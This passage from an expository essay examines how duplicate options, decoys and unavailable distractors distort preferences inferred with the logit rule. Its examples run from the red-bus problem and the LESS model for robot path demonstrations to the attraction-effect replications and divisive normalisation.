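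Luce and Raiffa had already described similar reasoning by an arbitrator between two people. If one person's best outcomes become unavailable, the old settlement may give that person everything they could still get, leaving only the other to concede. In that case, the arbitrator changes the settlement. Kalai and colleagues likewise suggest that when a voter always picks the middle candidate, two opposed motives may explain the choices better than a long list of rankings.

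The post uses an imagined example and offers no evidence that people bargain with themselves in this way. To apply the idea, an observer would have to infer two sets of utilities and a bargaining rule from one person's choices, and a model with enough subagents could fit a great many records of choices. But unlike the explanation of the diner's choice, the idea predicts that someone who knew exactly what all three evenings would be like would still switch from the party to the walk when staying home became possible.

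## Duplicate options: buses, and paths around an obstacle

Unlike the frogs' legs in the diner example, a duplicate of an option already on the menu gives the chooser no information. It also adds nothing new to choose, yet it changes the logit rule's predictions. In Debreu's original version of the red-bus problem, from his 1960 review of Luce's book, a listener chooses between a recording of Debussy's quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony, then gets a third option, the same symphony under another conductor. Later writers replaced the recordings with a car and two buses.

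Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking the blue bus, and does each half of the time. The bus company then adds a red bus with the same route, timetable and fare. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, the car should keep its share of 1/2 and each bus should get 1/4. Under the logit rule, the three options have equal weights, so the car's share falls to 1/3. With buses in nine colours, it would fall to 1/10.

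The sensible shares satisfy regularity but violate IIA, because adding the red bus raises the odds of the car over the blue bus from 1 to 2. One duplicate bus makes a logit observer overrate the car by ln 2. With nine buses, the error grows to ln 9, or about 2.2.

### Nested logit and the attribute rule

*Nested logit* drops the assumption that private tastes for similar options are independent. The analyst sorts such options into groups, called nests, within which tastes can be correlated. The chooser in effect picks a nest and then an option from it. The weight of a nest is

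(Σ exp(u(x)/λ))^λ,

where the sum runs over the options in the nest and λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, this is the ordinary logit rule. As λ approaches 0, a nest becomes worth no more than its best member. If the car and both buses have a utility of 0, the bus nest has a weight of 2^λ. The car's share is then 33 per cent when λ is 1 and 41 per cent when λ is 0.5, and it approaches 50 per cent as λ approaches 0.

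An analyst using nested logit has to decide in advance which options belong together. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, show how to recover the groups from the choices themselves, given enough variety in the options and menus. Their *attribute rule* treats each option as a bundle of attributes:

P(A | S) = Σ [w(x) / W(S)] × [s(x, A) / s(x, S)], where the sum runs over the attributes x that A has.

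Here w(x) is the value of attribute x, and W(S) is the total value of all the attributes in the choice set. The intensity s(x, A) is the degree to which option A has attribute x, often 0 or 1, and s(x, S) is the sum of these intensities over all the options. The chooser first picks an attribute with probability proportional to its value, then picks one of the options that have it.

For example, suppose "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2. With one bus, the bus gets 60 per cent of choices and the train gets 40. With three buses, each bus gets 20 per cent and the train still gets 40. No single set of logit weights can produce this pattern, in which each bus is more popular than the train when only those two are available, but the train is the most popular of all four options.

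Attributes can also overlap. In another of the paper's examples, one large airline flies to two destinations that the traveller likes equally, and two small airlines each fly to a different one of them. The traveller picks the large airline 3/4 of the time against either small one, but 1/2 of the time when all three are available, because the two small airlines together duplicate the large one. Under the logit rule, the pairwise choices imply that the large airline has three times the weight of each small one, so the traveller would pick it 3/5 of the time from all three.

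Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model, so, like probit, it cannot explain how adding a decoy makes another option more popular.

### From buses to paths

A robot arm's possible paths normally have near-duplicates, but some kinds of path have many more than others. For example, there may be far more ways to cross open space than to squeeze between two obstacles.

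Bobu and colleagues adapt the attribute rule to this setting. They describe each path by its features, such as its length and its distance from an obstacle. Each combination of feature values counts as one attribute, and its value is the exponential of its reward R. Every path then has exactly one attribute, so the sum in the attribute rule reduces to a single term:

P(path) = [exp(R(path)) / Σ exp(R)] × [1 / number of paths with the same features].

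The sum counts each combination of features once, so paths with identical features share the probability of a single option, as the buses did.

Two real paths hardly ever have exactly the same features. The last step therefore replaces the count with a sum of similarities:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other).

This sum runs over every available path, including the path itself. The similarity s, suitably scaled, is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the features diverge. For a continuum of paths, the sum becomes an integral that measures how densely other paths lie around this one. Bobu and colleagues call the rule LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

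Suppose one path passes an obstacle on the left and three pass it on the right, all equally good. If the right-hand paths have a similarity of k to each other and 0 to the left-hand path, each of them has a density of 1 + 2k. The probability of choosing the left-hand path is then 25 per cent when k is 0, as under the logit rule, 40 per cent when k is 0.5, and 50 per cent when k is 1.

Transport researchers had been using a correction of the same form since 1999. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes this correction, the path-size logit, as widely adopted. In the version that *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) applies to cyclists, the exponentiated utility of a route is multiplied by

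path size = Σ (length of link / length of route) × (1 / number of candidate routes that use the link).

A route that shares no roads has a path size of 1. If two routes share half of their length, each has a path size of 3/4.

Both corrections count neighbouring paths regardless of whether anyone would want them, so even an unpopular path can distort the shares of the others. Suppose L and B are equally good and dissimilar, and C has a similarity of 0.6 to B but a reward 3 lower. Under LESS, adding C raises L's share from 50 to 60 per cent, although hardly anyone picks C. LESS can therefore violate regularity by helping the option that C does not resemble, whereas a typical decoy helps the option it resembles.

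### One path on the left, three on the right

To test LESS against the logit rule, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Three people failed an attention check. The 40 in the control group saw one path to the left of the obstacle and its mirror image to the right, and 19 (47.5 per cent) chose the left. The other 37 saw those two paths and two more on the right, all with the same length and number of turns.

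The control group's choices let us compare the two models without knowing what people care about. They imply that the left-hand path has about 0.9 times the weight of the right-hand one. With three right-hand paths, the logit rule then predicts that 0.9/3.9, or 23 per cent, of people will go left. If the three paths count as complete duplicates, LESS predicts the same 47.5 per cent as in the control group. Of the 37 people who faced this choice, 15 went left, or 41 per cent.

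This differs significantly from the logit prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The test treats the 47.5 per cent as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 against the logit rule. The researchers' equivalence test shows only that the true share is within about 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction and within about 28 points of the logit prediction.

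People also favoured the right-hand path that kept closest to the edge of the grid over the other two, which neither model predicted. They may have cared about distance from the obstacle, in which case the three paths were not exact duplicates. LESS would predict the 41 per cent if the similarity between the paths were about 0.6 instead of 1.

### What duplicates do to inference

An observer who uses the logit rule learns too little when someone chooses a path with many near-duplicates, and too much when they choose a path with few. Suppose the observer thinks the person is equally likely to give each right-hand path twice or half the weight of the left-hand one. With one path on each side, either choice makes the odds 2 to 1 that the person prefers the side they chose.

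With two duplicates added on the right, the logit model predicts that someone who prefers the right picks a given right-hand path with probability 2/7, and someone who prefers the left picks it with probability 1/5. Choosing that path therefore favours a preference for the right by only 1.4 to 1. Someone who prefers the left picks the left-hand path with probability 2/5, and someone who prefers the right picks it with probability 1/7, so choosing it favours a preference for the left by 2.8 to 1. If people treat the three right-hand paths as one option, both ratios should still be 2 to 1, as they are under LESS.

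Jern and colleagues' participants, who counted a second identical bag as extra evidence, may have made the same mistake as the logit observer.

Bobu and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters by simulating people who demonstrated paths across a grid with two objects. For each of eight rewards, they randomly drew 150 sets of demonstrations from the logit rule and 150 from LESS, for a total of 1,200 sets from each. Both models then inferred the reward from every set. On average, each model gave the true reward a higher probability when the demonstrations came from its own rule. We would expect this of almost any two models, so the simulation supports LESS only to the extent that people choose according to LESS.

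In one set, the demonstrations lay in a crowded region, and LESS assigned high probability to the true reward while the logit observer remained uncertain. In another set, two demonstrations passed fairly close to the lower object and lay in a more crowded region than the rest, which avoided both objects. LESS gave weight to both groups and split its probability between two explanations. The logit observer gave almost no weight to the two crowded paths and concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid both objects. That happened to be correct, but it would have been just as confident in the wrong answer if the two paths near the object had been the isolated ones.

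LESS also requires knowing which features make paths seem alike. In a further simulation, the similarity a person saw between paths depended on each path's average position on the grid, which the observer ignored. LESS still did better than the logit rule. The researchers are cautious about this result because if a hidden feature made every path look distinct, people would choose much as the logit rule predicts.

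### Twelve people and a robot arm

In a more realistic test, 12 people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. They had to keep the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own body in the third. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the observer compared each demonstration with a random sample of them. The true reward was also unknown, so the researchers measured consistency instead. They drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 paths to 1,000, and checked how much the ten conclusions at each size disagreed.

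When the observer learned from one person's demonstration at a time, LESS was generally more consistent. In the laptop task, it had a clear advantage with samples of 10, 30 and 100 paths, and none with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. In the third task, the two models differed significantly only with 1,000 paths, perhaps because the demonstrations were more ambiguous.

The result reversed when the observer pooled all 12 demonstrations to learn what people want on average. The logit rule was then more consistent, most clearly with the smallest samples. Bobu and colleagues suggest that at least one of the 12 demonstrations is likely to fall in a sparse region and dominate the logit inference, whichever sample the observer draws. The conclusion would then be stable but not necessarily right, since it would depend mainly on whoever moved the arm most unusually. Without a known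 reward, the experiment cannot show which model was more accurate. The study therefore gives someone with plenty of varied demonstrations no clear reason to prefer LESS.

### Who decides what counts as similar

Gul and colleagues define duplicates by a person's choices rather than by the objects themselves. Two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes how often the person chooses anything else. The red and blue buses are duplicates for our commuter, but not for someone who enjoys riding in red buses. Checking this requires observing many choices from many menus, and a robot may see only one demonstration. Its designer therefore has to choose which features to use to compare options and how quickly similarity falls off with distance.

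Geometry is one way to decide which paths around an obstacle count as duplicates. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) groups paths into homotopy classes, where two paths are in the same class if one can bend smoothly into the other without crossing an obstacle. This separates paths that go left from paths that go right without any choice of features. But it puts a path that passes very close to a laptop in the same class as one that stays far from it on the same side, and the laptop's owner may care a great deal about the difference.

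Another approach is to ask people which options are similar. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed participants three robot paths at a time, asked which two were most alike, and used the answers to train a network to place similar paths close together. In a study of ten people, who each answered 100 such questions, the network's description of a path was twice as predictive of the features that mattered as a random network's. It also helped with learning the preferences of people whose answers were not used to train it. However, the researchers had told participants beforehand which two features mattered, and some found it hard to judge similarity when both changed at once. The method still learns rewards with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so the similarity answers change how each path is described but do not correct the choice rule.

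People can agree on the distances between options and still share weight among near-duplicates differently. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, study this problem for sets of similar items, such as overlapping tests in a benchmark. In an example like theirs, there is one left-hand path and three nearly identical right-hand ones. If the three are equally alike, each should get 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should first count as one, which gives 1/8 to each of them and 1/4 to the third. A tiny shift can turn one arrangement into the other, so a rule that follows both principles will sometimes give very different weights to almost identical paths. Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the requirement that a cluster's total weight stay fixed, and instead require that a new near-duplicate affect only the weights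 of items near it.

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, argue that no single threshold can separate duplicates from independent items. They group items at every threshold up to a limit and average the resulting weights. Their main example is a news feed flooded with paraphrases of one claim, but near-identical answers in language-model training raise the same problem. The method needs a measure of distance between items. Because this measure determines what counts as a duplicate, they say people should choose it openly and by agreement. A robot's measure must also match what the demonstrator finds similar, whatever anyone else agrees on.

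### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) still uses the plain logit rule to infer a user's goal from how they steer a robot, and describes the rule as widely used for this purpose. Other recent methods change the set of alternatives or the structure of the choice, and this can reduce the influence of duplicates even when they weren't designed to do so.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) avoids large random samples of paths. Its algorithm computes the best path under its current estimate of the demonstrator's costs, compares that path with the demonstration, updates the estimate and repeats. In tests with a simulated moving point, it kept only the latest path as an alternative, so near-duplicates could not accumulate. When it keeps more paths, it weights each by its probability,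 regardless of how similar the paths are. Those tests used demonstrations generated by a solver, so they don't show whether the method suits human choosers.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead invents options by drawing feature values uniformly from their possible ranges. It then asks a person or a language model to compare the resulting "imagined" paths, many of which no robot could follow. Uniform sampling avoids creating the crowded regions that LESS reweights. This works for comparisons that the researcher sets up, but not for demonstrations, where the physical world determines the alternatives.

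*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has the model closest to nested logit. The demonstrator first chooses a plan and then a movement that carries it out, each by a logit rule. Going left or right around an obstacle could be the plan, and the exact curve the movement. Having many ways to carry out a plan then need not make the plan more likely to be chosen, provided the model does not raise the plan's score for each of them.

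Better data on human choices would help decide between these models. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) asked participants to divide 100 per cent among four paths, which yields much more information per person than the single choice in the LESS study. Its model ranked the paths as people did, but often gave the least popular ones a probability of zero. Repeating this exercise with and without an added near-duplicate path would be a stronger test of LESS than 37 single choices.

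Transport researchers have more experience with this problem, and they increasingly use the same mathematics. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that, under stated assumptions, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning uses the same equations as recursive logit. In recursive logit, a traveller chooses one road at a time while looking ahead to the destination. This removes the need to list routes, but the model is equivalent to an ordinary logit choice among all possible routes, so it still treats overlapping routes as separate options.

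Researchers have two main remedies for the IIA problem. Nested recursive logit lets the amount of randomness vary from road to road, so the utilities of overlapping routes can be correlated. The other remedy adds a term for the traffic the model expects on each road. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) notes that adding this term reduces the problem but requires a separate calculation for every pair of origin and destination.

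That drawback matters for datasets as large as modern route data. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Tran and colleagues warn that a neural network can improve predictions without revealing why people's choices of similar routes are correlated. They want researchers to specify a test that would distinguish the researchers' model from one that treats options as independent, such as predicting how traffic will divide when a second road opens beside an existing one.

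## Decoys: a worse option that raises the share of the one it resembles

A near-duplicate usually takes most of its share from the option it copies. But if the copy is slightly worse, it can make the original more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* with 153 business students, who chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and types of photographic film.

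Each product had two attributes. In one problem, the first beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. The second cost $2.60 and was rated 70, and the third cost $1.80 and was rated 40. The first beer *dominates* the third because it costs the same and is better, but the second does not dominate it, because it costs more. This makes the third beer a decoy, with the first as its target and the second as its competitor. The *attraction effect* is the increase in the target's share when the decoy is added.

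The decoys took only about 2 per cent of choices. Yet in 18 of 24 comparisons the target's share was larger with the decoy than without it, and the average gain was 9.2 percentage points. One of the cars, for example, got 44 per cent of choices against a single rival and 66 per cent when its decoy was also offered.

IIA would fail even if the decoy had taken buyers only from the competitor, since that would change the odds between the target and the competitor. Regularity also fails because the target's share rose, so differences in taste between people with fixed rankings cannot explain the result. A logit observer who saw only the three-car menu, and saw nobody pick the decoy, would estimate that the target's utility is ln(66/34), or 0.66, higher than the competitor's. From the two-car menu, the observer would estimate that it is 0.24 lower.

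These comparisons are between different groups of students. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was much smaller. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. In 109 cases a student switched between target and competitor, and in 69 of these the student had chosen the target when the decoy was there.

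The effect also depended on the decoy's position. Decoys that were worse than the target only on its weaker attribute, such as the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, raised the target's share by 13 points. Those that were worse only on its stronger attribute, such as a $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, raised it by 4 points. A low-quality decoy may help more because it widens the range of quality on offer, which makes the 20-point gap between the two main beers look smaller. But a decoy with a rating of 30 helped no more than one with a rating of 40, so the wider range cannot fully explain the difference.

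Huber and colleagues also suggested that people may take the decoy for a popular product and want to choose what others choose. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this in choices of beer, cars and television sets. To that extent, people infer something from the decoy, as the diner does from the frogs' legs on the menu, although their conclusion may be false.

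### Three places for a third beer

Suppose buyers will pay 4 cents for each extra point of quality. The $1.80 and $2.60 beers are then equally good value, so they lie on a line of equal value on a plot of price against quality. Psychologists distinguish three effects by where the third option lies on this plot. The first decoy in the table comes from the experiment, and the other two are invented. All three should make buyers more likely to choose the $1.80 beer over the $2.60 one.

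| Effect | Third beer | Position | Why the $1.80 beer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $1.80, quality 40 | Below the line, dominated only by the $1.80 beer | It clearly beats the third beer |
| Compromise | $1.00, quality 30 | On the line, beyond the $1.80 beer | It becomes the middle option |
| Similarity | $2.64, quality 71 | On the line, next to the $2.60 beer | The two expensive beers split their buyers |

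Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. The similarity effect goes back to Amos Tversky's 1972 work. It is a milder version of the red-bus problem, with near-duplicates instead of exact ones.

A neighbour on the line therefore reduces the share of the option beside it, while one just below the line can increase it. A rule based only on the distances between options will get one of these cases wrong. LESS, the rule for robot paths, assumes that an option loses share to its close neighbours. If the car and its decoy have a similarity of 0.6, LESS would raise the observer's estimate of the target's advantage from 0.66 to 1.13, further from the −0.24 that the two-car menu implies.

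### The *Economist* subscriptions

The best-known decoy comes from a subscription page of *The Economist*, which the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describes in *Predictably Irrational* (2008). The magazine offered a web edition for $59, a print edition for $125, and a bundle of both for $125. Print alone was the decoy, because the bundle added the web edition at no extra cost. Of Ariely's students, 84 per cent chose the bundle, 16 per cent chose the web edition, and nobody chose print alone. Without the print-only option, 32 per cent of students chose the bundle and 68 per cent chose the web edition.

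A logit observer who sees only choices from the longer menu concludes that

u(bundle) − u(web) = ln(84/16) ≈ 1.66.

The same observer concludes from the shorter menu that the difference is ln(32/68), or about −0.75, and so reaches opposite conclusions from the two menus about which subscription the students prefer. Combining the data does not help, because with groups of equal size, the fitted model would predict that 58 per cent choose the bundle from either menu, which is far from both results.

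The swing of 2.41 is also far larger than usual. If a decoy raises the target's share from 50 to 59 per cent, as Huber and colleagues found on average, the estimate moves by only 0.37.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, point out that the same example appears in a 2004 paper by Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, where the gain is smaller. Of 30 MBA students shown the shorter menu, 43 per cent chose the bundle, compared with 72 per cent of 29 others shown the longer one. With groups this small, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 5 to 53 percentage points.

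Frederick and colleagues tried to replicate the result twice, first with people at a picnic, who filled in a questionnaire in return for an ice cream, and then with 2,003 Google Surveys users. The table shows the bundle's share of choices and the utility difference that a logit observer would infer between the bundle and the web edition. The figures for the 2004 study assume that nobody chose print alone.

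| Choosers | Share without print-only | Share with print-only | Inferred difference without | Inferred difference with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely's students | 32% | 84% | −0.75 | +1.66 |
| MBA students, 2004 | 43% | 72% | −0.28 | +0.94 |
| Picnickers | 26% | 23% | −1.04 | −1.11 |
| Google Surveys users | 25% | 21% | −1.11 | −1.07 |

In both replications, IIA held almost exactly, so the observer would have reached nearly the same estimate from either menu. A second group of picnickers, who could also decline to subscribe, showed no attraction effect either.

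The Google result is hard to interpret because 18 per cent of people chose print alone. Google Surveys interrupts people on their way to a web page, and some probably clicked at random to get rid of the question, which could hide a real effect. But 9 per cent of the picnickers offered the same three options also chose print alone, so perhaps the option is less obviously pointless than it looks to people who teach the example.

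### A map of decoy positions

Most experiments test a few decoys in positions the researcher picked. Dumbalska and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, instead put the third option everywhere on the plane. They recruited 358 people in the United States, who first guessed the monthly rents of 250 houses from photographs. The 231 whose guesses agreed well enough with those of an earlier group qualified for the main task, and the analysis covers 189 of them.

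In the main task, participants played an estate agent looking for the best value for a client. Each trial showed three houses, with a rent for each and a row of stars as a reminder of the participant's own earlier guess. House A was always modest and cheap, and house B was always better and more expensive by a matching amount. The third house could have any combination of ten quality levels and ten rent levels, including combinations that made it the best of the three. Participants ranked all three houses, so the researchers could compare A with B even when the third house came first. Each session had 530 trials, and accurate rankings earned a bonus.

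The participants favoured the expensive house, ranking B above A about 70 per cent of the time. A third house that acted as an attraction or compromise decoy shifted preferences by about 3 to 5 per cent in the expected direction. One that dominated A but not B shifted them away from A by a similar amount. The similarity effect did not appear on average.

Participants who showed a strong attraction effect also tended to show a strong compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect. Only 22 per cent of participants showed all three effects in the textbook direction.

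Dumbalska and colleagues explain the whole map by a single principle: people judge each attribute relative to the options on show, which pushes its perceived value away from theirs. In their *adaptive gain model*, the perceived value of A on attribute i is

1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − m − c) / s)).

Here v(A) is A's actual value on the attribute, m is the average over the options shown, c shifts the reference point up or down, and s sets how steeply perceived value rises around that point. Perceived value follows an S-shaped curve, steep near the average and flat far from it. The model takes a weighted sum of the two attributes' perceived values for each option and applies the logit rule to the totals.

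For example, suppose the target scores 3 for quality and 8 for cheapness, and the competitor scores 8 and 3. With equal weights, c at 0 and s at 1, both total 0.50 when they are the only options. Adding a decoy with a quality of 1 and a cheapness of 8 lowers the average quality from 5.5 to 4. The target's perceived quality rises from 0.08 to 0.27, because it is now nearer the steep part of the curve. The competitor's rises only from 0.92 to 0.98, because it was already near the top. Perceived cheapness falls a little for both. The totals become 0.56 for the target and 0.51 for the competitor. If the logit rule multiplies these totals by 4, the target is chosen in 55 per cent of the choices between the two. If the third house has a quality of 5 instead of 1, it dominates the target, and the same calculation favours the competitor.

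The model predicted held-out choices better than three other ways of scaling values to the menu. In a statistical breakdown of the maps, one factor accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, which the researchers take as evidence for a single mechanism. That figure may overstate the support for their theory, because the description of the analysis mentions no step that removes the general preference for expensive houses. The factor may partly reflect that preference instead of the influence of decoys.

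The experiment shows that the odds between A and B depend on the third option, but it cannot test regularity because every trial had three houses. Castillo points out that researchers have used the term "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity.

The model would also be harder to use for preference inference than its good fit suggests. Dumbalska and colleagues had each participant's valuations of the houses before the choices began, and then fitted five parameters per person to hundreds of rankings. An observer who has only the choices must estimate the valuations as well. Because c can make the compromise effect positive or negative, the observer must also learn something about the individual to know in which direction to correct for it.

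### When the effect shrinks, vanishes or reverses

Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies, which covered the subscription example and many other products. They suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing every attribute with a number. In one study, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy for the risky gamble. When the researchers gave the chance of winning as a percentage, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent. When they showed the chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24 to 26 per cent.

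The contrast was more striking for televisions. A decoy raised the target's share from 33 to 57 per cent when picture quality was given as a numerical rating, but lowered it from 53 to 35 per cent when people saw sample pictures instead. A drop in the target's share is called a *repulsion effect*. It did not recur when the researchers repeated the study online with 4,033 people, but the decoy's effect still differed between numbers and pictures. Across the project, they found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests with purely numerical descriptions, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of 27 in which people could judge at least one attribute directly, such as by sight or taste.

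Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 kinds of product. They got only 11 reliable effects, fewer than they should have found if the effect were as strong as they had assumed. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that many of these tests could not have worked. They argued that a decoy has little influence on people who already have a clear preference between target and competitor, and that people must be able to see that the target dominates the decoy. The decoy also should not be repellent. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) explains that adding a rotten apple to a choice of fruit is a poor test. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) see the condition about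 clear preferences as a limitation of the literature, which had studied only people close to indifference.

The reply explains some of the failures, but probably not the subscription result. Without the decoy, the bundle got 26 per cent of the picnickers' choices, only a little further from an even split than the 32 per cent it got among Ariely's students. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, also designed a film-choice test that met the reply's conditions, and found no effect.

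The effect can also occur when options aren't presented as numbers, however. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence for it in two of three experiments that showed the options as points on a scatterplot, and inconclusive results in the third. A scatterplot makes it easy to see that one option beats another on both attributes, which is much harder with two films. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) still describes it as unclear why the effect arises only in particular domains.

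Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, discuss how layout and time influence these effects. In one series of experiments, listing the options in rows and their attributes in columns produced attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. Swapping the rows and columns produced the similarity effect, weakened the attraction effect and reversed the compromise effect. When people picked the largest of three rectangles, a decoy made them more likely to choose the target if the rectangles were in a line, and less likely if they formed a triangle.

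Decision time matters because people need to notice that one option dominates another. The attraction and compromise effects grow when people have longer to decide, while the similarity effect can appear within a quarter of a second. Across eight experiments with no time limit, the fastest decisions showed a reversed attraction effect. Spektor and colleagues suggest that people begin with a blurred impression of the options, in which a slightly worse decoy is hard to tell from its target and so competes with it. As the impression sharpens, people can see that the target dominates the decoy.

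People who learn about options by trying them may never think in terms of two attributes. *Violations of economic rationality due to irrelevant information during learning* (Spektor and Seidler, 2022) describes three stocks, two of which tend to rise and fall together while the third moves the other way. The third stock's results stand out, and people choose it more often. A new option can therefore raise the share of one existing option just by rising and falling with the other. The new option's average return and risk would not reveal this effect.

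Lang's review, the most recent overview of the field, covers 460 tests of 15 context effects in leading marketing journals. It records how researchers ran the tests but does not average their results, so it cannot show how large the attraction effect is. It does show a more complicated pattern than a strong effect in the laboratory and a weak one in real life. In one study, the attraction effect grew when people had to pay for what they chose, whereas the compromise effect shrank in similar comparisons. Letting people try a product sample weakened the attraction effect. An option to buy nothing strengthened it in one study and seemed to weaken it in another.

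Some of the findings about layout are also less certain than they look, because Lang lists two studies in which the attraction effect did not differ between layouts that emphasised attributes and layouts that emphasised options. The best-supported conclusion is that the effect is robust when numbers describe the options, which Rath and Marupudi call a consensus in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*. Whether the effect also occurs with other kinds of description seems to depend on details that researchers do not yet understand.

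### Correcting for a decoy

If decoys mainly influence people who are almost indifferent between the target and the competitor, an observer who ranks the two in the wrong order has made a minor mistake. The mistake becomes serious when the observer uses the choice to estimate how much someone cares about an attribute, and then applies that estimate to other choices.

Suppose a beer drinker values quality at 4 cents a point and so is indifferent between the $1.80 and $2.60 beers. A decoy leads the drinker to choose the cheaper one 60 per cent of the time. If the observer knows that a dollar is worth 2 units of utility to this person, the logit rule gives

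2 × 0.80 − 20q = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41,

where q is the utility of one point of quality. The observer concludes that q is 0.06, or 3 cents a point, when it is really 0.08. Now offer the drinker a $3.40 beer with a rating of 95 against the $1.80 beer, with no decoy. The extra 45 points are worth $1.80 to the drinker and cost only $1.60, so the drinker picks the better beer 60 per cent of the time. The observer values them at about $1.34 and predicts 37 per cent.

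The right correction for a decoy's influence depends on how the options were presented and how long the person took to choose. If a buyer compared numerical ratings in a table, the observer should probably lower the estimate for the option that dominates the decoy. If the person looked at photographs, the right correction may be zero, and if they made a snap judgment, the observer may even need to raise the estimate. A record of only the options and the choice does not contain enough information to tell these cases apart.

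An observer who can ask questions can also reduce the bias by asking people how much they would pay for each option. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, context influences these stated prices less than it influences choices. An observer who controls the menu can leave the decoy out, or use a decoy for each option in turn and average the results.

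The data from Huber and colleagues show how well averaging might work, if we assume that nobody chose the decoys. For the cars, the inferred advantage of the first car averages +0.37 when the decoys resemble it and −0.71 when they resemble its rival. The midpoint is −0.17, close to the −0.24 inferred without decoys. But for the restaurants, the midpoint is −1.46, against −0.85 without decoys. Each group had only about 40 students, so some of that gap may be chance, but we can't rely on opposite decoys to cancel out.

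## Options that are seen but cannot be chosen

A decoy can shift choices even when hardly anyone picks it. Some options cannot be picked at all, such as a sold-out dish that is still on the menu. The dish is no longer in the diner's choice set, so under the logit rule it has no influence. Yet researchers have argued for over a decade about whether a valuable *unavailable distractor* makes people worse or better at choosing between the remaining options.

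If a valuable distractor makes it harder to tell A from B, choices between them will be closer to even, and an observer who ignores the distractor will underestimate the difference in value between A and B. If the distractor makes the comparison easier, the observer will overestimate the difference.

### Dividing each value by the total

The argument that valuable distractors do harm starts from a limit on how fast neurons can fire. Louie, Glimcher and Webb (2015), in *Adaptive neural coding*, review evidence that the brain copes with this limit by representing values relative to one another. In one part of a monkey's parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, each neuron responds to a possible eye movement to a particular region of the visual field. It fires faster when that movement earns a larger reward, and more slowly when the rewards for looking elsewhere increase, even if the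 reward for its own movement stays the same.

A rule called *divisive normalisation* describes this pattern:

R(A) = r × (v(A) + b) / (σ + Σ v(x)), where the sum runs over every option x on show.

R(A) is the neural response to A, v(A) is A's value, r sets the maximum response and b is a baseline. The larger σ is, the less the other options affect R(A). *How does value distract?* (Summerfield and Dumbalska) uses the simplest version, in which the response to each option is proportional to that option's share of the total value.

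Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. With a distractor worth 2, their coded values are 10/20 and 8/20, a gap of 0.10. With a distractor worth 12, they are 10/30 and 8/30, a gap of 0.067. A still ranks above B, but neural activity is noisy, so the smaller gap makes the chooser more likely to confuse them. If the logit rule multiplies the coded values by 10, the person picks A over B 73 per cent of the time with the first distractor and 66 per cent with the second. An observer who ignores the distractor will infer a utility difference of 1.00 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

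If the options shown have the same total value in every choice, the person merely looks more careless. If the distractors differ between choices, the observer can also misjudge which differences matter more to the person. For example, options worth 6 and 5 beside a distractor worth 1 have a coded gap of 0.083. The observer would conclude that this difference matters more to the person than the difference between 10 and 8 beside a distractor worth 12, even though the first difference in value is half the second. An observer who trusted the theory could include the division in the choice model, as Webb, Glimcher and Louie do in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*.

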